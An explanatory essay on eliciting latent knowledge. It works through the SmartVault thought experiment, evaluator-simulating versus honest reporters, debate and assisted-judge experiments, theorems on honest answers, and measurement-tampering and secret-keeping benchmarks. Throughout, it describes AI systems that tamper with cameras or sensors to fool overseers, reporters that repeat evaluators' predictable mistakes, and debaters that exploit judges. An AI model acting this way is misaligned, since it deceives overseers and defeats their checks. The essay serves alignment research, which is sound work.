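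The Center replies that a plan may be too brittle for this. In its extreme example, the AI system first installs a device that stores a hash of the system's next 50,000 actions and cuts the power to its motors if the actions do not match. A hash is a short code computed from a long sequence, and it almost always changes if any part of the sequence does. Altering action 34,279 to produce an absurd image would therefore stop the system, and no tampering would occur. A more realistic plan might have to prepare early for chaotic influences, so that a change at step 17 affects what is possible at step 140. The covert and visible plans might still share an abstract similarity that the AI system could recognize, but a human comparing the two lists of actions would not see it.

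### Better-informed evaluators

Christiano and colleagues also consider making the people who label training examples more knowledgeable, for a model that will answer questions about the vault. If the labels contain only what an observer would conclude from the footage, the model can do well by repeating those conclusions, including any mistakes. Labels from someone who knows more might prevent that.

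That person could be a human operator who runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the observers and then labels the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of if they looked. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on flaw 9. An equally clever observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them and concludes the camera is fine. The operator's label is correct because knowing what you did is much easier than working out what someone else did.

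This helps with failures hidden from the present evaluator. But humans can understand all of the hundred flaws, so a model could match all the operator's labels by checking for each one. It could still miss a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The operator could not have designed such a plan, so the training data would contain no correctly labeled example of it.

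AI assistance could extend what the operator knows. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges between them. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones for AI systems, which break them down further until a human can check the smallest pieces directly. Christiano and colleagues set aside any serious faults these methods may have and assume that the assistants are honest and as capable as their training budget allows.

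Christiano and colleagues think that even with assistants' help, a gap remains between what the predictor knows and what people can learn. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments that improve its forecasts. Assistants might need much more computation to teach people the same facts. For example, training a program to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than building the SmartVault without it, because people will have strong incentives to build the unprotected version. The objection therefore concerns failures that people can't detect with a practical amount of computation. With unlimited computation, the assistants might teach the operator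 everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues also allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the objection.

Their third proposal, imitative generalization, uses this kind of search to find the change to a person's picture of the world that would let the person, with AI help, best predict the footage. Even if this method is efficient enough to use, the resulting picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the video accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could work out how the new picture relates to such familiar concepts by studying it, perhaps within a few years, but they do not expect to have that much time.

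### Possible failures and probable ones

These counterexamples do not show that better checks will fail in practice. The Alignment Research Center says it is "only claiming that these failures are possible" and does not estimate how likely they are. Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail with little warning soon after the systems reach human level.

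An owner who has to protect a diamond next year can reasonably ask how much harder she would be to fool with each added check. She should probably install sensors if the only way around them is an army of tiny machines that can counterfeit an egg. The possibility that the system looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds deserves more weight, because it requires no unknown physics.

### Experiments with assisted judges

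Experiments on questions with known answers can measure how much AI help improves human judgement, at least for errors hidden from the current evaluator.

The results for debate are fairly encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, and about half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Those in the basic debate condition then read a debate between two copies of a stronger AI model and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants had a single AI consultant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.25%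 before, 48.75% after).

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a judge who has read one of these debates is still often wrong. Combining several judges' answers by a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges talk to one another after the debate did not help.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. A consultant can mislead judges more than that average suggests. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of their final answers were right. If the diamond was gone, a SmartVault that earned its ratings by reassuring the owner would be in much the same position as that consultant.

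Judges can also do worse than the AI model they are checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but did not improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

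Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had outperformed either alone. Part of that success probably came from people who already knew answers that the model did not. This advantage shrinks as models learn more. These studies used old models, so the gap between judge and model may already be wider.

The kind of help raters get also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident, and the human raters' majority vote otherwise, gave an accuracy of 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those raters could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected from web pages.

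Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. A short debate between two AI answers did not improve their accuracy either. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

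The raters benefited from quotations that other people had written, and a program guaranteed that the quoted words were on the web page. But in the SmartVault, the AI system the owner is checking may control the evidence. An assistant that directed her to the clearest footage of the diamond would make her more confident in the picture.

AI assistance seems to work well on routine checks where reliable documents exist. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers check details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. Those using the assistant were at least as precise as unaided reviewers on all seven requirements, and on six they found at least as much of what they should have found. They sometimes relied on the assistant too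 much but still caught most of its mistakes.

It is less clear whether help for the judge can keep up as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. For a given difference in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

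An AI system could replace the human judge, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results when weaker AI models judged their debates. When they gave the models no prior beliefs to adopt, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.4% and lowered a much smaller model's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also review two studies of debate in training. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

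## Why a model trained to answer may repeat human mistakes

When no practical check would reveal the picture, the owner could still try to learn about it from the predictor. The predictor outputs only video, so she first has to train a model to answer her questions, and she can supply correct answers only for cases she understands. Training on those answers might produce a model whose answers report what the predictor represents, or one whose answers report what she would have concluded from the footage herself.

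### Attaching a reporter to the predictor

Christiano and colleagues start with the method an engineer would probably try first. They add a reporter to the predictor. The reporter takes a question and the predictor's internal state and produces an answer, so it can use everything the predictor has inferred, including facts that never appear on screen.

To get training data, they suggest letting a weak AI system operate the vault. People can follow its simple plans from the video and the list of actions, and if it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily. These people answer questions about the episodes, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, but only when they are confident of the answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. After that, the owner asks the reporter about plans she cannot follow.

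She cannot train the reporter on those plans, because she would label the diamond as present whenever the picture looked flawless, whether or not it was there. She has to hope that the reporter stays honest about them. She has some reason to hope, since the predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words.

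A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it always says "banana", would fit all the data from 2021. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic training methods to avoid such a contrived failure, but they do worry about a much less strange one.

### Two reporters with the same answers in training

Suppose the predictor and the owner each reason with a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by arrows). The two nets need not have the same variables. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in the building, recording what is there. The owner's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

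An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates from the predictor's net to the human net. It goes through the predictor's points, finds the diamond and gives the matching value of the owner's variable. An evaluator simulator (their "human simulator") takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, then uses its own copy of the human net to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

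Both reporters say the diamond is gone when a robber visibly carries it off. If a flawless picture covers the lens, the honest reporter still says the diamond is gone, but the simulator says it is on the pedestal. If the owner rated plans with the simulator's help, the search would still select the picture, as it did before she had a reporter.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the simulator fails because of how it finds answers, not because it wants to please the human evaluator. The simulator reasons for itself from the video instead of looking up the answer in the predictor, and training on questions that people can answer gives it no ability to answer harder ones. A reporter that reasoned quite unlike a human could fail in the same way. On this view, the designers need a reporter with the right structure more than one with the right objective.

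That seems right for a reporter that never reads the relevant part of the predictor, since it can't hide a fact it doesn't have. But the predictor may need a good model of human behaviour to forecast footage with people in it, and a reporter could reuse that model to predict what the owner will think. Christiano and colleagues consider this possibility but concentrate on a reporter that builds its own model of people, because preventing the reuse would not rule out that kind of reporter.

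### Correct labels and wrong ones

Training compares the reporters' answers with people's labels. The table gives the number of matches on 1,000 invented training cases.

| Labels | Evaluator simulator | Honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 wrong in a way the simulator can predict | 1,000 | 990 |
| 10 wrong at random | 990 | 990 |

With perfect labels, both reporters score 100%, so the labels don't favor either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip. More cases of the same kind would not help, since the reporters would agree on those too.

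Now suppose that in ten episodes a thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy, and the person labelling them wrote each time that the diamond was still there. A simulator can learn that glass copies fool this person, so it matches all ten labels and scores 100%. The honest reporter scores 99%, so training penalizes it for answering correctly. If the ten wrong labels were random typos instead, the simulator couldn't predict them. Its best prediction would be the correct answer, and it would miss the same ten labels as the honest reporter.

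Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce predictable errors. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could recheck the few examples that most affect what the reporter does. A method that learned the honest reporter from 10,000 examples could also tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. But even if these methods worked, the reporters would only score equally well in training, as in the first row of the table. For that reason, Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no errors.

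### Theorems about honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two added kinds of variable, decisions that an agent makes and utilities that training rewards. The other variables, called chance variables, describe the world. An arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides.

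Their main example is a model that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the readings, but nobody measures it, so the developers cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to utility. In the SmartVault, the diamond's presence plays the same role as sunshine when the owner cannot tell whether the diamond is there.

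The diagrams can also represent a change in circumstances, such as a wind gauge that jams and always shows no wind. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy under every such change. A robustly capable weather reporter whose reward depended on the real wind would stop repeating the jammed gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other readings.

An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in the question. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Write P for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world and o for what it has observed. The answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest if

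P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = z | o) for every possible value z.

A football referee shows how honesty and truthfulness can differ. Suppose he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report an offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful, because he lacked the information to do better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he mistakenly believes that someone has bribed them. When he overrules a correct call, he is also honest but not truthful, this time because his model of the world is bad.

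This kind of honesty covers only the agent's best guess. A predictor that gave a probability of 0.4 to a picture covering the lens could honestly answer that the camera shows the room, even though the owner of a valuable diamond would want to know about that probability. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models usually assert facts instead of listing probabilities, and they note that other readings of a question would call for other definitions.

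Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest answers are also true. The agent must be able to guess correctly, meaning that its observations leave only one possible answer. The theorem builds on the earlier result that robust agents must learn a causal model of their surroundings. As an agent becomes more capable, its model approaches the true one, in which the correct answer has probability 1, so it must eventually give that answer a probability above one half. Its best guess is then always right, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

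This result is hopeful because developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones. This is true even when an agent has too little information, since it does best by giving its own best guess if it is rewarded for true answers. For example, the referee with fallible linesmen would still follow them if a perfect video review scored all his calls afterwards.

The proof covers almost all environments with one decision and one utility that meet two conditions. The best answer must depend on circumstances, and the answer must not affect the reward by changing something else in the world. A reporter that comments on recorded episodes could meet the second condition, but one whose answers determine which plan the SmartVault carries out might not, if its reward depended on the plan's outcome. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same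 variables, so the proof does not address any mismatch between their concepts.

### What the impossibility result proves

The owner has no perfect video review, so her reporter's reward depends on a fallible judge. Friedl and colleagues approach this case through a general lemma about ambiguous training environments. An environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Lemma 1 applies when the two goals call for very different behaviour outside training. If training may produce any agent that performs optimally in the training situations, it may produce one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal in new ones.

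The proof constructs an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal in every situation. This agent is also optimal for the right goal in the training situations, because the same policies are best for both goals there, so training may produce it.

Friedl and colleagues then add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator makes a best guess from its own evidence, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth, as happens with the glass copies.

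Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's, so an agent that maximizes reward must repeat the mistakes it can predict. The theorem covers only agents that earn the maximum reward. A reporter that stays honest about the glass copies and scores 990 out of 1,000 is not optimal, so it is not robustly capable in the theorem's sense. Real training often stops short of the optimum, and Christiano and colleagues think a method with a built-in preference for the honest reporter would still find it if there were few enough errors.

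Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it. In this case, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations may produce an evaluator simulator instead of an honest agent. This follows from Lemma 1, because rewarding the most probable truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same policies throughout training but different ones outside it.

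The theorem shows that such training may produce a simulator, so the training does not guarantee an honest reporter. It gives no probability for this outcome, and it would still hold if every reporter ever trained turned out to be honest.

The theorem depends just as much on the condition of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Gradient descent very probably favours some reporters over others, but it counts as indifferent as long as nobody knows which. The theorem would no longer apply if developers changed their method to favour honest reporters, or discovered that it already did.

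Under this definition of indifference, training may produce any agent that does perfectly in training, so the conclusion that it may produce a simulator follows almost directly. The main claim to establish is that a simulator does perfectly in training, and the table's first row shows a small example of this.

### An old problem about learning from examples

A sceptic could say that none of this is specific to honesty. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so examples alone can't determine which rule a learner will follow in new cases, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The same argument shows that a spam filter may fail on next week's mail, but engineers have still built good spam filters.

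Friedl and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe Lemma 1 as more general than the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The "banana" reporter is another example, and nobody abandons training because of it.

But the owner's situation is worse than the engineer's for two reasons. First, the rival rule describes how the labels were actually produced, by a person who looked at the evidence and wrote down what she believed. A learner could easily arrive at that rule, but would have to be very unlucky to arrive at "banana". Second, the usual ways of catching a bad rule are missing. When a spam filter fails, users see the spam and complain, and engineers add the new examples to the training data. But when a simulator fails, the owner sees a diamond on the screen and an answer that agrees with it. Testing the reporter on fresh cases that she can label doesn't separate the two rules,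 because both pass.

So the sceptic is right that the theorems reveal no new obstacle to learning. Their main use is to spell out assumptions that the 2021 argument left informal, so that researchers can see which ones a proposed method breaks. The word "impossibility" also needs careful reading, because nothing in Theorem 5.2 contradicts Christiano's 2021 estimate of perhaps a 50% chance that some method could recover latent knowledge even in the worst case.

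Ordinary learning succeeds even though many rules fit the same training data, because training favours some rules over others and those it favours are often right. Designers who want an honest reporter therefore need training to favour honesty over other rules that give equally good answers.

### Preferring simple or fast reporters

A regularizer is an extra penalty that depends on something other than whether the answers match the labels, such as the size of the model. When two reporters match the labels equally well, training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

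A preference for simpler models seems to favour honest reporters. A reporter that simulates the evaluator has to contain an entire model of how a person interprets the vault, while an honest reporter only has to translate the predictor's variables into the person's. The translation could be even simpler if the reporter had to answer only one question, such as where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary grows as the two nets become more different, while the model of the person stays the same size. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose next state depends on whether they are alive and how many of their eight neighbours are. In their example, people live in this world and see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. These people think in terms of objects that flicker or drift in recognizable ways, while the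 predictor tracks every cell.

To report whether a certain object is present, an honest reporter must store the object's exact pattern of cells. A simulator needs only the rough rules by which people recognize objects from the counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those rules take 10,000 units to write down and the patterns take one unit per cell. The honest reporter is then ten times simpler than the simulator if the patterns contain 1,000 cells in total, but ten times more complex if they contain 100,000. In the second case, a penalty on complexity selects the simulator.

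Another proposal penalizes the reporter's computing time. An honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from scratch for each question. A larger predictor gives the honest reporter more computation to reuse.

The counterexample is a training set in which people's reasoning is easy to imitate. The simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, while the honest reporter may have to check many of the predictor's variables for a single answer. Harder cases do not necessarily help, because neither reporter will find an answer that depends on, for example, breaking a strong code. Christiano and colleagues are less sure of this counterexample than of the one against simplicity, and they leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could make honesty the fastest policy.

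They also consider penalizing reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen, which rips an hour later in view of the camera. If the predictor works through events in order, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. A simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches the rip, because it isn't clear before then that a viewer will notice.

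But the order can be reversed. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so well that no viewer will ever notice, and decides later whether to take the diamond. After the tampering, the owner will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber takes it. A reporter that only predicts her belief can therefore answer sooner than one that determines whether the diamond is safe, so this penalty would favour the first reporter.

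### Comparing a reporter's answers with one another

Researchers have also looked for signs of honesty in the pattern of a reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas from 197 contest entries, 32 of which won prizes. A prize meant that a proposal overcame the counterexamples the Center had listed so far, not that it solved the problem.

A simulator gives the same answers about a real diamond and a flawless picture of one, since both produce the same video. One idea is therefore to reward a reporter during training if its answers vary with the predictor's internal state. However, a reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video, which would make its answers vary without making them more accurate.

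Random stories should be of little use, so many entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. But a reporter can put useful information into an answer without making the answer true. If nobody can check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can use its answers about the moon as a code. Designers can exclude such remote questions, but when viewers cannot rule out tampering, they also cannot use the video to check many nearer facts. The Alignment Research Center admits that this objection also relies on the pessimistic assumption that the reporter can find a workable code with little computation.

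Sam Marks proposed looking for sudden jumps in a model's answers across similar cases. For example, a thief might commit ten robberies, each time raising a screen in front of the camera. The first time takes one second, and each later time takes half as long as the one before. In the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing. An honest reporter would answer that the diamond is gone in all ten cases. A simulator would give that answer for the first nine but change it for the tenth, although the last two robberies are almost identical. Training could penalize such jumps.

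To apply the penalty, though, designers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its picture of the world in something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state, even though the new sentence describes a very different world. The honest reporter's answers would then jump too, perhaps more often than the simulator's.

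People could also compare answers about pairs of similar plans. If a reporter mentions tampering only in the plans where a person could see it, that is suspicious. A reporter could learn to pass these comparisons too by keeping its false stories consistent, though it is unclear how much computation this would take. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat and that cheating might sometimes take little computation. They call their argument far from watertight, and they think it quite possible that some consistency check would make honesty much easier than lying.

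Several of these counterexamples require a predictor that is enormous or that stores facts very differently from how people do. If a predictor's variables were close to the owner's, the dictionary would be short, and a preference for simplicity might well be enough.

### Feedback from inside the predictor

A reward could also depend on the predictor's internals, and Friedl and colleagues name feedback from interpretability methods as future work. If the developers could identify the internal state that represents a picture covering the lens, they could penalize any reporter that contradicted it, and the two reporters would no longer receive the same reward.

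But a probe trained on the same easy cases might detect what a viewer would believe, so it would have the same ambiguity as the reporter. To remove it, the developers need evidence that does not come from the labels.

Abram Demski's prize-winning entry, as the Alignment Research Center describes it, looks for such evidence in how the predictor computes its forecasts. The method starts by choosing a question and supposing that its answer had been different. It changes the predictor's state as little as possible so that the reporter gives the new answer. It then recomputes everything that depends on the changed part and asks the reporter further questions.

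In the SmartVault, the reporter's answer might be that a picture covers the lens, and the developers would look for the smallest change that makes it answer that the lens is clear. With an honest reporter, the change should affect the predictor's representation of the picture, and the recomputed forecast should then show darkness when the lights go out. A simulator's answer depends on the forecast video, so a small change to the video might be enough to alter the answer. The predictor computes the video last, so that change would affect little or nothing else.

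The test makes most sense for a predictor that really is a Bayes net, because the arrows show what to recompute. In a neural network, the developers would first have to decide which parts of the computation count as consequences of the change and how to tell a small change from a large one.

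## Experiments that hide the truth from the training signal

The owner of the SmartVault has no answers to score a method against, so researchers test methods for recovering latent knowledge on questions they can answer. They hide some of the answers, train a model or a probe with only the information that someone in her position would have, and score the result against the hidden answers.

Researchers often interpret a method's score by comparing it with a ceiling, which is the score the same model gets when trained on the hidden answers. A low ceiling suggests that the model never had the facts, so the method may not be at fault for failing to find them.

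### A vault written in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turns the SmartVault into a collection of short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object in it. Code for a protector and a robber then adds, removes or replaces objects. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list.

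In one example, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is equally hard. The protector's code has already overwritten the functions that report the shine and describe the list for printing, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond. Other programs replace Python's built-in print function. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives, as opposed to real positives, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

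The trusted set contained 5,000 programs built from simple templates that never produce a fake positive. The untrusted set contained 20,000 programs, some built from harder templates. In this set, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, and the rest had at least one negative measurement. The researchers knew which positives were fake but kept this information out of training. Because the trusted set had no fake positives, a detector that learned "all the measurements are positive" would do as well on it as one that learned "the diamond is there", just as an evaluator simulator can match an honest reporter.

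The detector gives every case a score, and the researchers measure how well the scores separate real positives from fake ones. Their "Real vs Fake AUROC" is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two fake ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the owner can't use it to decide how low a score should worry her.

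Roger and colleagues started from models that they had trained to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways of turning these into detectors:

- The simplest baseline trains a model on the trusted set and relies on it to generalize correctly.
- Another method trains a probe to recognize cases in which the measurements disagree, since a disagreement may be the trace of tampering that only partly worked. The researchers then apply the probe to cases in which all the measurements are positive.
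- "Dirtiness probing" separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look least like the trusted cases.
- Concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set. If n is a vector of length one that points from the average activation for negative cases to the average for positive cases, the method replaces each activation z with z − ⟨z, n⟩n.
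- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves part of the untrusted data out of the training for the overall verdict, so that the model has less reason to connect signs of tampering with a positive verdict.

The benchmark has three other datasets with the same structure. The table lists the hidden fact in each and compares the techniques' performance with the ceiling.

| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements | Result |
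|---|---|---|---|
| Code vault | Whether the diamond is in the list | Shine, hardness, printed text | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | What three audit checks would find | The probe for disagreeing measurements did best but stayed far below the ceiling |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Three properties of the edited text | The same probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
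| Program correctness | Whether a program does its task | Results of test cases | No technique closed much of the gap |

Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently, as close to the ceiling in one place and far from it in another. The results on the stories are clearer. Probes trained on the trusted set of easy cases scored significantly below 0.5 on the hard cases, so they tended to rank the fake positives above the real ones.

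The most successful probe on the stories and the text properties relies on incomplete tampering, because it learns from cases in which only some measurements were tampered with. A search that successfully tampered with every measurement at its first attempt would leave no such cases. The benchmark also has no AI system that learned to tamper, because the researchers wrote or generated the examples themselves. They consider the vault their least realistic dataset. The program correctness dataset is closer to ordinary practice. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

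### Looking for truth without labels

Another approach, contrast-consistent search, needs no measurements or labels to find a candidate for truth inside a model. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022. The method takes pairs of inputs that differ only in the answer, such as "Is 7 a prime number? Yes" and "Is 7 a prime number? No". It then looks for a probe whose two probabilities, p and q, make this penalty small:

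(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that always gives 0.5 by 0.25, and one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 by only 0.0025.

Other properties besides truth come in opposite pairs. If a character in the prompt holds an opinion, exactly one of the two answers agrees with it. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the search can settle on this agreement instead of truth, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The penalty also stays the same if p and q are swapped, so the method cannot distinguish truth from falsehood. Researchers have used labelled examples to decide which end of the scale means true. Roger found that some probes with random weights scored well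 after that step alone, so part of the method's success may have little to do with the search.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this method and others on models that gave false answers to questions they could answer correctly. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the model was trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight openly available models and 12 sets of questions.

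They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and applied them to prompts with Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the untruthful and the truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The AUROC was 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's answers and 0.87 at the ceiling. The best method recovered 75% of this gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79.

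That method used correct labels for Alice's easy questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the same questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, which is how people without labels would want to use it.

These results are good evidence that a model can still represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, particularly in its middle layers. (Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers as internally unusual without recovering the right ones.) But the probes were trained on labels that distinguished the truth from Bob's opinion, and the owner of the SmartVault has no labels that distinguish the truth from her own. Because the training labels marked 23 + 14 = 47 as false, a probe that tracked Bob's opinion would have done badly in training. The only other thing a probe might have tracked instead of the truth was the answer the model was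 about to give. In the SmartVault, a reporter that tracks the owner's opinion matches every label she can provide.

### Features more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested whether such methods still work under conditions closer to those in which people would need them. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some of the methods used no labels, including contrast-consistent search and a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model its own earlier answers as examples. Others learned from an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that what they learned would carry over to harder tasks.

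One test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution instead changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by at most 2. The researchers suspect that agreement is more prominent in the models' activations than punctuation or tense, so methods that look for a prominent feature are more likely to find agreement.

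A test with politicians' statements gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether each statement was accurate, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were some combinations of many probes.

The character's opinion is the more worrying of these for the SmartVault, because a method has to avoid recovering the owner's opinion. If the predictor's model of the owner is more prominent than its representation of the diamond, a search without labels could return her opinion instead of the truth.

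Real training data may also contain very few examples of what one wants to detect. The researchers took sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, and made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. At 99% and 100%, no method trained on these examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The method trained on number comparisons was unaffected by the imbalance and reached 0.87 on the larger model, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. On the mathematics problems, however, training on incorrect solutions alone did not harm contrast-consistent search, which surprised the researchers.

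Their third test mixed the mathematics problems with political claims that have no factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middle scores to the political claims. The researchers measured the share of the spread in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of about half would mean equal confidence on both. The share was below 60% for every method, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. An owner who asked about something the predictor had no information on, such as a slow poison in the vault, might therefore get an answer as confident as any other.

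Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and pairing searches without labels with training on easy questions. Both approaches helped in some tests but not reliably. The researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and they admit that some of their datasets are artificial. Still, the results are a reason to distrust earlier successes on cleaner data, and the researchers warn that in real use such a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

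### Models that keep a secret

Other experiments hide one specific fact in a model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Two are versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one of which gives hints about a secret word while the other gives advice suited to the user's gender. The third is a 70-billion-parameter Llama that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt.

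A smaller model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret. In the baseline condition, it saw only one exchange with the secret-keeper. In other conditions, it also received the output of a technique for eliciting the secret. Some techniques used only text, and others used the secret-keeper's activations.

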